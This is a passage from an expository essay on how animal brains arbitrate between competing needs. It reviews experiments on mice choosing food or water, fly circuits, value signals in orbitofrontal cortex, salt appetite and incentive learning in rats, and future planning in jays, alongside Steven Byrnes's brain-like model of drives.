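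Many evolutionary psychologists think that evolution produced much more of this specialisation. Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and others argue that a procedure good for choosing food would be bad for choosing a mate or noticing a cheat, so selection should have favoured a separate mechanism for each. Cosmides's best-known evidence is that people do much better on a logic puzzle when solving it means catching someone who has taken a benefit without meeting the condition for it. Emotion Researcher's *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations* describes a similar proposal for social rules, in which a dedicated system learns a group's rules, makes people follow them and motivates them to punish those who do not.

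In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, Byrnes acknowledges that most evolutionary psychologists would reject his claim that the cortex learns from scratch, but he lists computational neuroscientists such as Randall O'Reilly among those who accept it. The disagreement is partly about where specialised mechanisms are located. Byrnes accepts that there are a great many, but puts them in the steering subsystem, where they shape what a person learns. Cosmides's puzzle does not decide the matter, because years of practice at catching cheats might also improve people's performance on it. It is well established that the steering regions contain many specialised circuits and that some cortical regions help with many different tasks. The claim that one planner, learned from scratch, serves every drive remains a conjecture.

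Even if general intelligence requires some innate drives, it may not require most of the human ones. Byrnes's list of drives it might require is short and uncertain, and includes curiosity and perhaps an innate tendency to attend to people and speech. He leaves out the social instincts, partly because some high-functioning sociopaths seem to lack several of them and still understand the world and other people well. These sociopaths still get hungry, tired and frightened, so their example shows only that a person can have this understanding without some of the human drives.

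Comparisons between species also suggest that the size of the learner matters more than the number of drives. According to figures that Byrnes collected, the telencephalon, which consists mostly of learning regions, makes up 87 per cent of the brain in humans, 79 per cent in chimpanzees, 51 per cent in chickens and 22 per cent in frogs. Yet frogs also need food, water, mates and safety, and must meet all these needs with one body. These species differ in many other ways, so the trend is only suggestive.

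## Hungry and thirsty mice choosing between food and water

Hunger and thirst are convenient for studying arbitration because an experimenter can create both in one animal and relieve them in small amounts. Aristotle wondered whether a person equally hungry and thirsty, and equally far from food and drink, would stay stuck between them. Later philosophers replaced the person with a donkey, known as Buridan's ass. Richman, Ticea and colleagues (2023) tried the experiment on mice in *Neural landscape diffusion resolves conflicts between needs across time*.

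### Two spouts at equal distances

The mice had been given limited food and water, and a clamp held each mouse's head in front of two spouts. One spout gave water and the other gave salted liquid food. The salt kept the food from quenching thirst and made it unappealing to a mouse that wasn't hungry. One odour meant that both spouts were ready, and another meant that neither was. After the first odour, whichever spout the mouse first licked towards released a drop. Trained mice made hundreds of choices in a session and stopped when they no longer wanted either food or water. The main results come from 15 mice and 22 sessions.

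The mice made the same choice many times in a row and then suddenly switched. Richman and colleagues compared this pattern with three simple strategies, and it matched none of them. A mouse that ranked its needs would fully satisfy its hunger before drinking, or its thirst before eating. A mouse that always served its larger need would, for example, drink until its thirst had fallen to the level of its hunger, then alternate regularly between food and water. A mouse that chose at random would show no pattern from one choice to the next.

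The lengths of these bouts fitted a geometric distribution, which arises when a bout has the same chance p of ending at every choice. The chance that a bout lasts exactly k choices is p(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹, and the average length is 1/p. The fitted value of p was 0.061, so an average bout lasted about 16 choices. The amount of salty food a mouse ate in one bout did not predict how much water it drank in the next, so the salt probably did not cause the switches.

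Mice generally repeated their previous choice more than 80 per cent of the time, and more than 90 per cent of the time when hunger and thirst were roughly balanced. Near-equal needs therefore did not make them freeze or keep switching between food and water. The previous choice also predicted the next one better than the levels of hunger and thirst did.

However, hunger and thirst are hard to measure. Richman and colleagues defined thirst as the number of water drops the mouse would still take before the end of the session, relative to a typical total, and defined hunger in the same way. On this measure, thirstier mice chose water more often, but some of that correlation follows from the definition. If a mouse will take 30 more drops of water and 10 of food, in random order, its next choice has a three in four chance of being water, however thirsty or hungry it is now. Better evidence that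 needs affect choices comes from mice deprived of only food or only water, which mostly chose what they lacked, and from experiments that created thirst artificially.

### A goal before the cue

Richman and colleagues recorded simultaneously from the frontal and motor cortex, basal ganglia, thalamus, hypothalamus and midbrain of seven mice, using four thin probes with 1,536 recording channels in total. They analysed activity in the second before each odour, when the mouse could not know that an odour was coming or which one it would be.

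About 20 per cent of the neurons in each session carried information about the mouse's next choice. These neurons were spread across many regions, and those in the hypothalamus and midbrain carried more information about the choice on average than those in the cortex. Most also responded to other things, such as the odour or how full the mouse was. A statistical classifier could predict the next choice with high accuracy from the combined activity of all the recorded neurons.

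This activity does not seem to have been only a trace of the last reward, because it predicted choices about as well after trials without a reward, and its predictions got worse just before a switch, when such a trace should still have been clear. Small movements of the face and body also predicted the choice, though less well than the neurons did. A harder problem is that food came from the right spout and water from the left, so some of the activity that predicted a choice of water may have been preparation to lick to the left.

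The artificial-thirst experiments partly address this problem. Richman and colleagues gave mice a light-sensitive protein in neurons that normally respond to a high concentration of dissolved particles in the blood, so that ten-second laser pulses could make the mice thirsty. Sated mice that had been ignoring the odours began choosing water after some pulses but not others. Mice that were only hungry sometimes switched from food to water and sometimes kept eating. When mice in either group began choosing water, they continued for at least ten seconds after the laser stopped. Each test included more than 60 pulses but used only two mice.

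In another test, the spouts were out of reach and there were no odours. The laser still shifted brain activity towards the pattern that preceded choices of water, and the activity slowly moved back afterwards. Thirst can therefore move the brain towards a water-seeking state when there is nothing to lick, although the test does not rule out some preparation to lick.

### A state drifting over a landscape

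Richman and colleagues explain these results with a model borrowed from the physics of diffusing particles. They represent the brain's current goal as a point x on a two-dimensional landscape with three valleys, one for water, one for food and one for everything else. When the odour arrives, the mouse drinks if the point is in the water zone, eats if it is in the food zone and otherwise does nothing. In slightly tidied form, the height of the landscape is

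U(x) = −log[sT·φ_w(x) + sH·φ_f(x) + φ_o(x)],

where T is thirst, H is hunger and each φ is a bell-shaped bump centred on one of the valleys. The number s sets how much hunger and thirst count relative to other needs. As the mouse drinks, T falls and the water valley becomes shallower. The logarithm makes the effect of need gradual. Doubling thirst lowers the bottom of the water valley by about log 2, or 0.7, whether the mouse was slightly thirsty or very thirsty to begin with.

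In each small step of time Δt, the point moves according to

x(t + Δt) = x(t) − g·Δt·∇U(x) + n·√Δt·ε.

The second term pulls the point down the slope of the landscape, ∇U, with strength g. The last term is a random jolt of typical size n√Δt, with ε drawn afresh at every step. If n is too large relative to g, the point wanders constantly between valleys, and if n is too small, it stays in one valley even after the other need has become more urgent.

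A switch in this model needs no trigger. The point sometimes drifts far enough to leave its valley, so a switch becomes more likely the longer the mouse waits between choices. When the needs are balanced and the point moves between the two valleys at a rate ω in each direction, the chance that the next choice will differ is

P(switch) = ½(1 − e^(−2ωt))

after a wait of t seconds. Suppose, for example, that the chance is 6 per cent after ten seconds. After a minute it would be about 27 per cent, and after a very long wait it would approach one half. The mice did switch more often after longer waits, though the fit was only moderate. On this account Buridan's donkey never gets stuck, because it is already inclined towards either the hay or the water when it arrives, and if it has to wait it may change its mind.

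Richman and colleagues fitted g, n and s to the mice's choices, so the simulated mice unsurprisingly had bouts of the right length. The brain recordings are a harder test because they weren't used in the fitting. As the model predicts, activity stayed fairly steady within a bout and crossed quickly from one side to the other at a switch. The model closely matched the artificial-thirst experiments only when g was made 3.3 times larger. A rival model, in which another part of the brain occasionally pushes the state from one valley to the other, matched the recordings less well. But the two models would be hard to tell apart if those pushes were frequent and varied in strength. The probes also sampled only a small fraction of the brain.

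### The value of persistence

In the wild, food and water are usually in different places, so an animal has to walk between them. Suppose they are a minute apart and a mouthful of either takes five seconds. Counting the walk, an animal that switches after every mouthful spends 65 seconds per mouthful, while one that switches after every 16 spends less than nine. Persistence therefore prevents the problem Minsky's animal had, which was wearing itself out walking between food and water. Bouts can also be too long, because the neglected need keeps growing. An animal does best with an intermediate balance of persistence and switching.

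Switching took the mice almost no effort, because both spouts were within reach of the tongue. Richman and colleagues also tested mice that could move freely in a chamber, where they had to press a lever and then run diagonally across to collect each drop. Each run took them through the centre, where food and water were equally far away, and they still chose in long bouts. The effort of travel in the experiment therefore can't explain the bouts. Mice may have evolved or learned to persist because switching usually takes a lot of effort, or persistence may be a side effect of brain states that change slowly. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

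### Other conflicts between needs

Whether a need controls behaviour also depends on whether the animal can satisfy it. In *Need-based prioritization of behavior*, Burnett, Funderburk and colleagues (2019) put a receptive female into the cages of male mice that had eaten freely or had fasted for 18 or 48 hours. Hungrier males spent less time mating when there was food in the cage, but without food they mated for about as long as fed males. The female's presence also made males eat less at every level of hunger, and they made up for it after she had gone.

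When a laser activated hunger-promoting neurons in well-fed males, they mated less than in any other condition, but again only if food was present. Male intruders had a different effect. Hungry residents were less aggressive towards them, especially with food in the cage, but the intruder's presence did not reduce how much the residents ate. So the needs have no fixed order of priority, and a conflict between two activities may affect one more than the other.

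Research on fruit flies has traced some of these conflicts to particular cells. In *Coupled sensing of hunger and thirst signals balances sugar and water consumption* (2016), Jourjine and colleagues describe four neurons excited by a hunger hormone and inhibited by a high concentration of dissolved particles. When these neurons are more active, the fly consumes more sugar and less water, and the reverse when they are less active. In *A neuronal mechanism controlling the choice between feeding and sexual behaviors in Drosophila* (2021), Cheriyamkunnel and colleagues found that males deprived of both food and mates usually fed before they courted. Tyramine, a chemical more plentiful in well-fed flies, inhibits neurons that promote feeding and excites neurons that start courtship.

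Flies also have to balance different nutrients. *Neural Circuits Underlying Behavioral Flexibility* (Devineni and Scaplen, 2022), a review of work on flies, describes two dopamine neurons that become more active when a fly lacks protein. One branch of these neurons makes the fly eat more yeast, which is rich in protein, and another makes it eat less sugar. The review also reports that a short burst of activity in a male's courtship neurons leaves him more inclined to court or fight for at least ten minutes, although the neurons soon fall quiet. Other cells must maintain this persistent state, just as a mouse's brain must when the mouse keeps drinking after the laser is off.

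*A state-dependent neural circuit resolves approach-avoidance conflict* (Bodas, Demirci and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which flies could reach food only by crossing a zone that gave them 75-volt shocks. About 70 per cent of flies that had gone without food for a day crossed within five minutes, compared with a small fraction of fed flies. But without the smell of food, starved flies avoided the shocks as much as fed flies did, so hunger had not simply made them less sensitive to pain.

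Bodas and colleagues traced the effect through three groups of neurons. The first releases leucokinin, a hunger signal that strengthens the second group's response to the smell of food. The second group then suppresses the third, whose activity makes the fly avoid shocks. When the researchers applied leucokinin to the brain without a food odour, the second group did not respond. When they activated the leucokinin neurons in fed flies, the flies crossed the shock zone more readily, but only if they could smell food. The circuit therefore reduces avoidance only when a hunger signal and a food odour are both present. This is a sensible way to handle the conflict without predicting what will happen on the other side.

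### Do brains compare needs on one scale?

Each of the fly circuits handles a particular conflict, so this approach requires many more circuits as the number of needs grows. Twelve needs can conflict in 66 pairs. An animal could avoid having a separate circuit for each pair by giving every option a single number for how good it is and choosing the highest. Neuroscientists call such a number a common currency, and Byrnes's valence signal would be one example.

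Levy and Glimcher made a well-known case for a common currency in *The root of all value* (2012), based largely on brain scans. When people consider how much they want something, activity in the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, and in neighbouring regions rises with its value to them. *The valuation system* (2013) combined 206 imaging studies of such signals. *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* argues against a common currency, but it reports that the same regions respond to money, smells, tastes, attractive faces and natural scenes. Activity in one area tracks how much money a person would give up to see an attractive face.

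These signals also change with need. Pastor-Bernier, Stasiak and Schultz (2021), in *Reward-specific satiety affects subjective value signals in orbitofrontal cortex*, offered monkeys choices between bundles of two rewards. As the monkeys consumed more of a reward, their choices showed that they valued it less, and the responses of orbitofrontal neurons fell accordingly.

In *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, Hayden and Niv (2021) doubt that the brain normally computes economic values. Someone choosing a flat could pick the cheapest, and compare sizes only if the prices were equal, without giving each flat an overall score. Neural activity that rises with value might instead reflect attention, preparation to act or the identity of the reward. In one early experiment on monkeys, neurons responded more strongly to the same reward when the alternative was worse than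 when it was better. Their activity looks more like the result of a comparison than a value on a fixed scale.

Hayden and Niv also point out that an animal can learn what to do without learning what each option is worth. Suppose four actions yield 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. A learner that adjusts only its tendency to perform each action may end up with tendencies of 0, 0, 1 and 0. It always gets the most juice available, but you couldn't tell from those tendencies that the second action is better than the first or that the fourth is as good as the third.

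Hayden and Niv suggest testing whether the signals add up as values should. If neurons encode value on a common scale, they should respond to a new combination of two 0.05-millilitre offers of juice much as they respond to a single 0.10-millilitre offer. Hayden and Niv knew of no experiment that had tested this.

Sripada (2026), in *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making*, replies that the juice learner does depend on a common currency, but uses it while learning. To adjust its tendencies, it needs a signal of how much reward followed each action, and that signal must put different kinds of reward on one scale. This is a good answer to the claim that such learning does without value altogether, but it concedes the important point that an animal trained this way need not compare values when it chooses. Its drives might combine into one number during learning and still act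 separately, or through a persistent goal, at the moment of choice.

Experiments that interfere with the orbitofrontal cortex have not settled whether the values encoded there affect choices. *Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices* cites electrical stimulation as evidence that they do. But *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* reports that switching off part of the region in rats did not change their choices. *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* notes that such results conflict, and that other regions also carry value signals.

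The mice's long bouts count against the simplest version of the theory, in which a mouse compares the current value of food and water afresh at each odour. Such a mouse should switch most often when its needs are nearly equal, but the mice repeated their last choice more than 90 per cent of the time in that state. A defender of the theory could add a bonus for repeating the last choice. Hayden and Niv warn that such additions risk making the theory circular, since one can explain any sequence of choices by supposing that values changed to fit it. The landscape model drops the fresh comparison at each odour but keeps something of a common scale, because hunger and thirst both affect the depth of its valleys.

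### From a goal to a plan

*The orbitofrontal cortex, food reward, body weight and obesity* argues that the brain puts rewards on a common scale but does not convert them into a common currency, because an animal must still know which reward it is pursuing. A thirsty mouse that knew only that a reward was worth seven units would not know whether to go to the stream or the grain store. The state that Richman and colleagues found carries this information. It differs between food and water, lasts from one trial to the next, and is available in many parts of the brain. A goal-neutral planner would need an input like this even if rewards were on a common scale.

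Yet the mice did not need a planner to use this state. Each had practised licking left for water and right for food, and the state only had to select one of these responses. Even the freely moving mice repeated the same two routes after several days of training. The experiment shows that mice arbitrate between two needs, but two separate habits could explain everything they did once a goal was set. To test whether hunger and thirst share a planner, one could block the usual routes, let a thirsty mouse discover a detour that also passes the food, and see whether it uses the detour to reach the food the first time it is hungry.

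## Rats and jays faced with needs they have not felt or do not feel now

Experiments on rats come close to this test. An experimenter lets a rat learn about a food or drink in one bodily state, puts it into another, and watches what it does before it has eaten or drunk anything in the new state. Psychologists call a change in how strongly an animal seeks a known outcome after its bodily state changes "revaluation". A rat with a goal-neutral planner should be able to use its old knowledge for the new need at once, as the woman in the city can when she looks for a notary. Some birds have been given a harder test, in which the need will not arise until later.

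### A lever that meant disgusting salt

Salt suits such experiments because laboratory food contains plenty of it, so a rat may never run short. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational ‘Wanting’*, implanted thin tubes in 12 rats to squirt liquids straight into their mouths. A metal lever slid out of the wall with a sound before each squirt of water about three times as salty as the sea. A lever on the opposite wall, with a different sound, came before sugar water. A third lever was followed by nothing. After at least 50 pairings, the rats approached and nibbled the sugar lever. They turned away from the salt lever, and some pressed themselves against the far wall.

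Robinson and Berridge then injected the rats with two drugs that produce the signals of a severe lack of salt, a state the rats had never been in. The next day the levers came out again, but no liquid followed. The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats went to it, sniffed and gnawed it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. Their behaviour towards the sugar lever and the meaningless lever hardly changed, so the drugs had not simply made them more active. Most of them also licked their lips or paws while the salt lever was out, as rats do when they taste something pleasant. A few days later, once their salt levels were back to normal, the rats were much less drawn to the salt lever, although they had not tasted the very salty water since the day of the test.

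The experiment shows that a need can change how rats respond to a cue they already know, without any new learning about the outcome. It does not show that the rats made a plan. Pressing the lever had never produced salt, and the lever was not salty, so gnawing it achieved nothing. In the wild, approaching a cue for salt would usually be useful. Robinson and Berridge mention reports that elephants in Kenya follow the smell of volcanic smoke back to caves where they have chewed salty rock. But an animal can walk towards an attractive smell without working out a route.

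The need was also new only to these rats, not to their ancestors, who ran short of salt often enough for selection to favour a salt appetite. A rat's genes can therefore specify in advance that saltiness is good when the body lacks sodium. A planner that serves an unfamiliar but inherited need is less general than one that serves a need no ancestor had and no gene specifies, such as finding a notary when one has a document to sign.

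### The incentive-salience formula

Standard models of learning can't easily explain the rats' sudden change of behaviour. In these models, an animal stores a value for each cue and adjusts it in small steps when the outcome is better or worse than expected. The stored value of the salt lever was strongly negative, and it should have stayed negative until the rats tasted salt in their new state and liked it.

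Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, had already proposed a formula for such cases. Incentive salience is their term for the quality that makes a cue attractive and attention-grabbing, which they distinguish from the pleasure of the reward itself. In their model, the incentive salience of a cue at time t is

Ṽ(sₜ) = r̃(rₜ, κ) + γV(sₜ₊₁).

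Here rₜ is the learned value of the reward or punishment linked to the cue, V(sₜ₊₁) is the learned value of what comes next, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later events count for less. The new element, κ, represents the state of the body. It is above 1 when the animal needs the outcome and below 1 when it has had enough. When κ is 1, the formula reduces to the standard model. Each need has its own κ, so a lack of salt changes the value of cues for salt but not of cues for sugar.

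The function r̃ has two versions. One multiplies the learned value by κ, giving κrₜ, and the other adds the logarithm of κ, giving rₜ + log κ. Multiplication works when a need makes something good even better, but it can't turn a bad thing into a good one. In Zhang and colleagues' simulations, the learned value of a salt cue settles at about −1.3. If κ then rises to 5, multiplication gives −6.5, so the cue should become more repulsive. Addition gives −1.3 + 1.6, or about 0.3, so the cue becomes mildly attractive.

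One could also reverse the sign by making κ negative, but this would reverse the ranking of the options too. Suppose that three drinks have values of −1, −2 and −3. Multiplying by −1 gives 1, 2 and 3, which makes the worst drink the best. Adding 4 instead gives 3, 2 and 1, which keeps the original ranking.

Zhang and colleagues supported the model with recordings from the ventral pallidum, a brain region that helps turn the value of rewards into action. The rats had learned that one tone signaled very salty water and another signaled sugar water. At first, its neurons fired strongly only to the sugar tone. When the rats lacked salt for the first time, and before they had tasted it again, the neurons fired at least as strongly to the salt tone as to the sugar tone. As Dayan and Berridge (2014) note in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, a rat can't walk up to a tone, so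 the firing probably reflected the cue's value rather than an approach to it.

The formula describes the change more than it explains it, because the modeller chooses κ and decides which cues it applies to. The rat's brain must somehow connect a lack of salt to the right lever on its own. Dayan and Berridge argue that this requires the cue to bring to mind what the outcome is, not just how good or bad it was. A stored value of −1.3 could stand for salty water or an electric shock, and only the salty water becomes desirable when the body needs salt. The rats must therefore have had at least a small world model in which the lever predicted a salty taste, though it did not need to look more than one step ahead. Dayan and Berridge suggest that the cue may have reactivated some of the brain activity that the taste had produced.

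The brain mechanism is less certain than the behaviour. Zhang and colleagues think that circuits involving dopamine combine bodily state with what the animal has learned. Robinson and Berridge found support for this in a separate group of rats, in which activity in these circuits increased most when the rats encountered the salt lever while short of salt. But *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* (van Swieten and Bogacz, 2020) describes an experiment by Cone and colleagues that fits this account less well. Rats that had learned about a salt cue while they had enough salt, and then encountered it while depleted, had dopamine responses to the salt but not to the cue. One would expect the same from rats that had never learned what the cue meant, and this result is one reason why van Swieten and Bogacz, among others, have built reinforcement-learning models of salt appetite.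 *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that blocking dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens, a central part of the proposed circuit, did not change salt appetite. Dopamine may therefore matter less for salt than for other rewards.

### Learning what a drink is worth

Rats do much worse when they must perform an action to get what they need. In experiments that Anthony Dickinson and Gerard Dawson published in 1988 and 1989, hungry rats learned to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets, or the reverse. Dickinson and Dawson then made the rats thirsty instead of hungry, and disconnected the lever and chain so the rats could learn nothing new during the test. Only the sugar water would relieve thirst, so a rat that could plan for its new need should have preferred the action that had produced it. The rats preferred that action only if they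 had previously consumed both rewards while thirsty.

Dickinson and his colleague Bernard Balleine call this process incentive learning. An animal learns through experience what a food or drink is worth in a given bodily state. Until then, the state has little effect on what the animal will do to get that food or drink.

Lopez, Balleine and Dickinson (1992), in *Incentive learning and the motivational control of instrumental performance by thirst*, tested whether the same holds when a need becomes weaker. They gave half of their 32 rats one flavoured sweet drink and the other half a different one. Before training, some rats tried their drink while thirsty and others tried it after drinking as much water as they wanted. All the rats then learned to press a lever for the drink while thirsty. Half of them had unlimited water before the test, in which the lever no longer produced anything. Lopez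 and colleagues compared the number of presses in the test with the number in the last training session.

| State when the rats first tried the drink | State during the test | Presses, as a share of the last training session |
|---|---|---|
| Not thirsty | Not thirsty | 40% |
| Thirsty | Not thirsty | 107% |
| Not thirsty | Thirsty | 66% |
| Thirsty | Thirsty | 53% |

Only the rats in the top row pressed reliably less than the others. The rats in the second row were no longer thirsty either, but they had never tried the drink in that state and kept pressing. When the lever began to deliver the drink again, both groups that weren't thirsty pressed less than thirsty rats did, relative to their training, so the drink had lost some of its appeal, which the inexperienced rats had not anticipated.

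Lopez and Paredes-Olay (1999), in *Sensitivity of instrumental responses to an upshift in water deprivation*, found the same pattern in the opposite direction. Rats that had learned to press a lever when they weren't thirsty did not press more once they became thirsty, unless they had already tried the drink while thirsty. Lopez and colleagues also describe an older experiment by Hendersen and Graham, in which rats learned to avoid a heat lamp in a hot room and continued to avoid it in a cold one, where its warmth would have been welcome. The rats stopped avoiding the lamp only if they had already experienced it in the cold.

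These results count only partly against a shared planner. In another experiment, Lopez and colleagues taught thirsty rats to press a lever for one drink and pull a chain for another. Each rat had also tried one of the drinks when not thirsty. When tested while not thirsty, the rats cut back on the action that produced that drink. They must therefore have known which action led to which drink, and combined this with what they had learned about the drink's value.

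Dickinson and Dawson's rats behaved even more like a goal-neutral planner. They learned how to get sugar water while hungry, and later used what they had learned to satisfy thirst if they had already experienced sugar water while thirsty. Different drives can therefore use the same knowledge about actions. Rats without that experience knew how to get sugar water, but their planning lacked the information that thirst had made this familiar outcome worth pursuing.

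### The lever and the flap

In Balleine's 1992 experiments on hunger, rats had to press a lever or pull a chain to get food, then walk to a tray and push open its flap. Rats that had learned to do this while hungry, and had never eaten the food when full, kept pressing the lever after a large meal but rarely opened the flap. They seemed to treat the same food, in the same test, as worth working for but not worth collecting. Rats that had learned when they weren't hungry pressed the lever slowly when tested hungry, but often opened the flap.

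In *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*, Byrnes (2024) explains these findings with two ways the body can change how appealing a thought is. Both use the thought assessors, which in his model learn to predict signals from the steering subsystem.

One pathway depends on the assessor that predicts valence, whose inputs include feelings of thirst. A rat that drinks sugar water while thirsty finds it very satisfying, so the assessor learns that the combination of thirst and sugar water is good. Later, when the thirsty rat sees the lever and thinks of the drink the lever used to produce, the assessor gives that thought a high valence and the rat presses the lever. A rat that has never drunk sugar water while thirsty gets no such prediction.

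The other pathway needs no experience of the new state. Some thought assessors predict bodily reactions, such as those that accompany a salty taste. These predictions can stay the same while the steering subsystem's response to them changes. The subsystem's innate circuits assign a negative valence to a prediction of intense saltiness when the rat has enough salt, but a positive one when it lacks salt, so the salt-deprived rat runs to the lever.

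Byrnes proposes that predictions of bodily reactions fade quickly when a delay or distraction comes before the outcome, while predictions of valence can extend over many steps. In the salt experiment, the lever stayed out for eight seconds and the squirt came as soon as it withdrew. A rat that presses a lever for food still has to cross the cage and open the flap. By the time it reaches the flap, the food is close enough for predictions of bodily reactions to work.

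He illustrates the difference with Dickinson's story about a holiday in Sicily. Dickinson ate watermelon one afternoon, drank too much wine and was sick that evening. The next morning he was thirsty and went looking for more watermelon. He felt no nausea until he could see the fruit, and he gagged when he put some in his mouth. The thought of a distant watermelon still had the appeal it had acquired on earlier occasions, and only a nearby one produced a strong prediction of sickness.

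In Byrnes's account, a rat's brain can hold all the information needed for a sensible choice without being able to combine it. The learning subsystem has stored the fact that the lever leads to sugar water, and the steering subsystem is innately wired to make sugar water satisfying during thirst. The brain cannot connect the two if the thought of a distant drink triggers no prediction that the steering subsystem can use.

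#### Pressing for no particular reason

Salt is a difficult case for this account, because salt-deprived rats will sometimes press a lever that used to produce salty water even if they have never been deprived before. They seemed to do this even when they had to walk from the lever to the drink. But an experiment by Dickinson and Nicholas in 1983 showed that the pressing did not depend on the lever having produced salty water. In simplified form, the cage had one door leading to salty water and another leading to plain water. The lever opened the salty-water door for some rats and the plain-water door for the others, while the remaining door opened on its own from time to time. When the rats became short of salt, both groups pressed equally often, although rats with more experience of salty water in the cage pressed more.

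If the rats had been planning to get salt, those whose lever had opened the door to it should have pressed more. Byrnes suggests that the cage itself made the rats expect salt, since they had often drunk it there. In his account, the steering subsystem then signaled that whatever the rat was thinking of doing was a good idea, and pressing the lever was an obvious thing to do. A rat can thus appear to work for what it needs without connecting the action with the need.

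#### Is it delay or the kind of learning?

*Motivational control of goal-directed action* (Dickinson and Balleine, 1994) instead attributes the difference to two kinds of learning. In Pavlovian learning, an animal learns that a cue predicts an outcome, and its bodily state directly affects the cue's influence. In instrumental learning, an animal learns that an action produces an outcome, and its bodily state affects the action only after it has experienced the outcome in that state. On this view, the salt lever's appeal changed at once because the lever was a cue, whereas pressing a lever for sugar water is an instrumental action.

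In Dayan and Berridge's computational version of this idea, a cue brings an outcome to mind, and the brain works out its value from the current state of the body. Planning an action instead relies on memories of how good the outcome was. A rat that remembers intense saltiness only as nasty won't plan to work for salt until it has tasted it again.

Opening the flap is an action that produces food, which is awkward for any account that depends only on this distinction. A defender could reply that a flap right in front of the food, and perhaps smelling of it, also works as a cue. Balleine, Dickinson and colleagues studied this more carefully in 1995. According to Byrnes, they found that experience in the new state mattered a little for actions just before the reward and more for earlier ones. This gradient fits his proposal about delay well, but it does not rule out Dayan and Berridge's view,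 because they also expect cues and actions far from the outcome to be harder to revalue.

Repeating the salt experiment with a gap of perhaps thirty seconds between the lever and the squirt could separate the explanations, provided training continued until the rats avoided the lever as strongly as before. If Byrnes's account is right, the lever would lose much of its sudden appeal to rats in need of salt. If the important difference is between cues and actions, the lever should remain attractive, because it would still be a cue.

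Practice complicates all of these explanations. In *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*, Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues replicated the finding that full rats keep pressing for food they have never eaten while full. But they also found that the effects of bodily state depended on how much training the rats had received. A rat that has pressed a lever many times may do so out of habit, without thinking of the food. Dayan and Berridge suggest another possibility: after long training, a rat may expect "something tasty" instead of a particular food. Such a rat would still be pursuing an outcome, but a change in the value of one food might not affect its behaviour.

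Similarity to familiar food or drink also matters. When other researchers used more dilute sugar water, thirsty rats favoured it without any special experience. Dickinson and Balleine suggested that the weaker drink tasted like water, which the rats had drunk when thirsty all their lives. Byrnes admits that something similar could explain the salt experiment, since the rats might occasionally have been slightly short of salt and eaten slightly salty food, but he doesn't think this is likely. In January 2026 he added that he had oversimplified the role of delay, at least for people. After Dickinson gagged on the watermelon, just thinking about it would probably have made him feel sick, so some predictions of bodily reactions must extend further ahead than Byrnes's original proposal allowed.

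### Needs that will come later

All of these rats had the relevant need, or had just been relieved of it, at the time of the test. People also act for needs they don't have yet, as when someone who has just eaten a large lunch buys food for dinner. The German psychologists Norbert Bischof and Doris Bischof-Köhler suggested that only humans choose an action because of a need they expect but do not currently feel, and in 1997 Thomas Suddendorf and Michael Corballis named this idea the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis. It is consistent with other animals doing things that have useful effects in the future, since a squirrel that buries nuts may simply have an urge to bury them.

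Jays are good subjects for testing whether animals can prepare for a need they do not feel now, because they hide food and return for it later. In 2007, Caroline Raby, Nicola Clayton and colleagues at Cambridge kept western scrub-jays in cages with a compartment at each end. In the mornings, they shut the birds in either the compartment that always contained breakfast or the one that never did. The food during this period was powdered, so the jays could not hide it. One evening, the researchers gave them whole pine nuts and access to both compartments. The birds hid roughly three times as many nuts in the compartment where they had gone without breakfast. In a second experiment, the two compartments offered different foods in the morning, and the jays tended to hide in each the food that it usually lacked.

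The jays had not practised hiding food in these places, so past rewards for doing so cannot explain the result. But a rule simpler than planning could. A bird might tend to hide food wherever it has been hungry, or to hide a particular food wherever that food has been scarce, without thinking about the next morning. Raby and colleagues also did not vary how hungry the birds were when they hid the nuts, which a direct test of the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis requires.

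In another 2007 study, Sérgio Correia, Anthony Dickinson and Clayton did vary what the jays wanted. A jay that has eaten a lot of one food temporarily prefers to eat and hide another. The researchers gave jays their fill of food A and then let them hide A and B. Before one group could retrieve its stores, the researchers gave it its fill of B, so that it would then prefer A. On the first trial, these birds mostly hid B, which they wanted at the time. On later trials, they shifted towards A, which they would want when they returned.

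This is better evidence that a future need can compete with a present one. Suddendorf and Corballis objected that the change came mainly from hiding less of B rather than more of A. The jays also changed their behaviour only after at least one disappointing return, so they might have learned that hiding B leads to a poor reward. Such learning would be unusual because the reward came long after the hiding, but finding a hidden item could revive the memory of hiding it and so link that action to the reward.

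Lucy Cheke and Clayton tried to meet the first objection in a 2012 experiment with a few Eurasian jays. The birds could hide two foods, A and B, in two trays. They would later open the first tray after eating their fill of A, and the second after eating their fill of B. To do well, they had to hide B in the first tray and A in the second, whichever food they wanted at the time. With experience, they tended to do so. A general decline in hiding the less rewarding food could not produce this pattern, since each food was the better choice in one of the trays. Learning from earlier returns to the trays could still produce it, if the birds learned about each combination of food and tray separately.

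A computer model published in 2023 by Johanni Brea, Clayton and Wulfram Gerstner strengthened the case for simple learning. It represented a food-hiding bird using variables for hunger, a memory for what the bird had hidden and where, and rules that adjusted its behaviour according to reward. The model did not simulate the future, yet it could account for the results of 28 experiments, including the ones on planning. This shows that a bird could produce those results without foreseeing its own hunger. It does not prove that real jays work in the same way, partly because the model was designed to fit known results, which is easier than predicting new ones.

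In 2021, Piero Amodio, Clayton and colleagues tried a more direct comparison, using a test in which a jay that planned ahead would distribute its food differently from one that merely hid more where food had been scarce. In two experiments, Eurasian jays did neither and spread their food roughly evenly over the available places. This casts some doubt on whether the original effect is reliable, at least in this species and with this procedure. The case that jays plan for future needs is therefore weaker than it looked in 2012, but the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis remains hard to confirm because an animal may fail a test for reasons unrelated to foresight.

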